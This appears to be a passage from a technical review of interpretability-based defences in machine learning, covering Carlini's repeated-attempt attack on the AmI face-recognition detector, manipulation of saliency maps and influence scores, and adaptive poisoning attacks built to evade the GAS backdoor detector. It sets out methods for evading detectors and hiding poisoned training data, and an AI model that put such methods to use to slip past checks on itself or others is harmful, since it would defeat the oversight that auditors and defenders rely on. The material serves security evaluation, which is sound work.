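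AmI first looks for the neurons that respond to each facial feature. It swaps one feature, such as the nose, into a face and records which neurons change. It then puts the original nose into other faces and records which neurons stay the same. Neurons that pass both tests are called "witnesses" for the nose. AmI then builds a second copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons. If the two networks identify the face as different people, AmI rejects the image as adversarial.

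AmI's inventors reported detecting at least 90 per cent of adversarial examples made with a strong attack designed by Carlini and Wagner. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concluded that it was not robust. Carlini chose a wrong identity at random, used only the original network to make an image that it assigned to that identity with high confidence, and then checked whether the second network made the same mistake. If not, he tried again. He eventually succeeded every time, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the final images, although it rejected 9.9 per cent of ordinary ones.

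The two results are less contradictory than they seem. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI rejected about 97 per cent of them. It could usually detect a single adversarial image but could not stop an attacker who kept trying, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can make the failed attempts in private. Carlini deliberately used this weak attack to show that AmI failed even against it, and expected an attack designed around the detector to need far fewer attempts.

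Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reran both studies and found that AmI depends heavily on a setting called β. The lower β is, the more the second network boosts its witnesses. If a witness's activation is three standard deviations above the minimum, the published formula multiplies that activation by about 1.2 when β is 60 and by about 1.6 when β is 5.

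With β at its default of 60, AmI detected 19 to 66 per cent of adversarial examples in six tests, far below the published 85 to 98 per cent. Ma and colleagues could reproduce the published rates only by choosing a different β, from 8 to 19, for nearly every attack. A real defender can't do this, because the right setting depends on an attack that hasn't happened yet. The results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

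When AmI's developers set β to 5, AmI detected all the images that had passed with β at 60. They took this as evidence that Carlini's attack had not defeated the method. But the attack had selected those images to pass at 60. A new attack could select images to pass at 5, and the developers didn't test one. They also didn't report how many ordinary faces AmI rejects at the stronger setting. Their other objection was that Carlini counted only images that fooled both networks in the same way. That is the right count for a security test, because an attacker would use those images.

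### Changing an explanation without changing the prediction

A defender who relies on explanations also has to consider that an attacker may falsify them. According to *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an imperceptible change to an image can drastically distort its saliency map without altering the prediction. Slack and colleagues caused explainers that only query a model to highlight arbitrary features without changing the model's real outputs. eXIAA also changes saliency maps while preserving the prediction, though its changes are not always much larger than those caused by random noise.

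Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric explanation in 2019. A saliency map shows the slope of the model's score, and where the score curves sharply, its slope can change a lot over a distance in which its height barely changes. Take a model with two pixels and the score

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

At x₂ = 0, the gradient is (1, 1), so the map shows both pixels as equally important. Raising x₂ by 0.0157, or four levels out of 255, increases the score by only 0.01 but changes the gradient to (1, 0), so the second pixel disappears from the map.

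A small change δ to a real image alters the model's score by about ∇f · δ and the gradient by about Kδ, where K is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. An image with 150,528 pixel values has a vast number of directions in which ∇f · δ is close to zero. The score may curve sharply in some of them, so the gradient could change a lot while the score barely changes. This suggests making the score less curved as a remedy. Smoothing the network's activations does this, and it also made maps steadier in tests by Bhusal and colleagues.

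Influence scores have a comparable weakness. Yadav and colleagues reported in 2026 that small changes to a model can shift them. The earlier two-parameter example makes such shifts easy to picture. There, the inverse Hessian multiplied one direction by 0.25 and the other by 100, and the training image's gradient was g = (1, −0.5). If the target's gradient is now v = (1, 0.02), then

v · H⁻¹g = 0.25 − 1 = −0.75

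If a slight change to the model turns v into (1, −0.02), the result is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and a harmful training image now appears helpful. Whoever trains the model is best placed to make such a change. An auditor who suspects the developer should therefore not accept influence scores from a model that the developer chose, even if they are calculated correctly.

### Assurance: attackers who know the defence

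The published tests of HINT and Delta-Influence used standard attacks that nobody had redesigned to evade these methods. Hammoudeh and Lowd redesigned attacks to evade GAS, so their tests are the most relevant evidence for judging whether such safeguards can be relied on.

In one version, the attacker knew how GAS worked and placed the backdoor trigger only on training images that already seemed to have little influence on a target. This lowered the detection score by just 7 per cent, to 0.93 out of 1, even though the attacker knew the network's random starting parameters. In a stronger version, the attacker adjusted the pixels of clean-label poisoned images both to cause the error and to keep their estimated GAS scores low. The detection score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the true target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28.

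That is encouraging, but the attacker had limited memory. Computing GAS during the attack took so much of it that the researchers had to use 40 poisoned images instead of 50, and only four surrogate checkpoints. These reductions lowered the attack's success rate from 78 to 64 per cent before the attempt to evade detection had much effect. An attacker with more memory could approximate GAS more closely.

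The clean-up was also incomplete, despite its perfect result on the target. When the attacker wanted a network to classify a chosen frog as a deer, removing 17.5 per cent of the poisoned images was enough to correct the prediction. The procedure then stopped and left the rest in the training data, where they could affect another model if a developer reused the dataset.

Hammoudeh and Lowd say their method may fail if there are too few poisoned images to stand out as a group, if there are so many that they no longer count as unusual (10 per cent of the data, for example), or if they seem no more influential than clean ones. The last case is the most worrying for assurance because whether an attacker can achieve it depends on the dataset, the model and the attack, so one research team's failure to achieve it does not rule it out. Abductive explanations give guarantees that hold whatever the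 attacker knows, but these guarantees cover changes to a test image rather than poisoned training data, and the methods that compute the explanations work only on networks far smaller than those in these tests.
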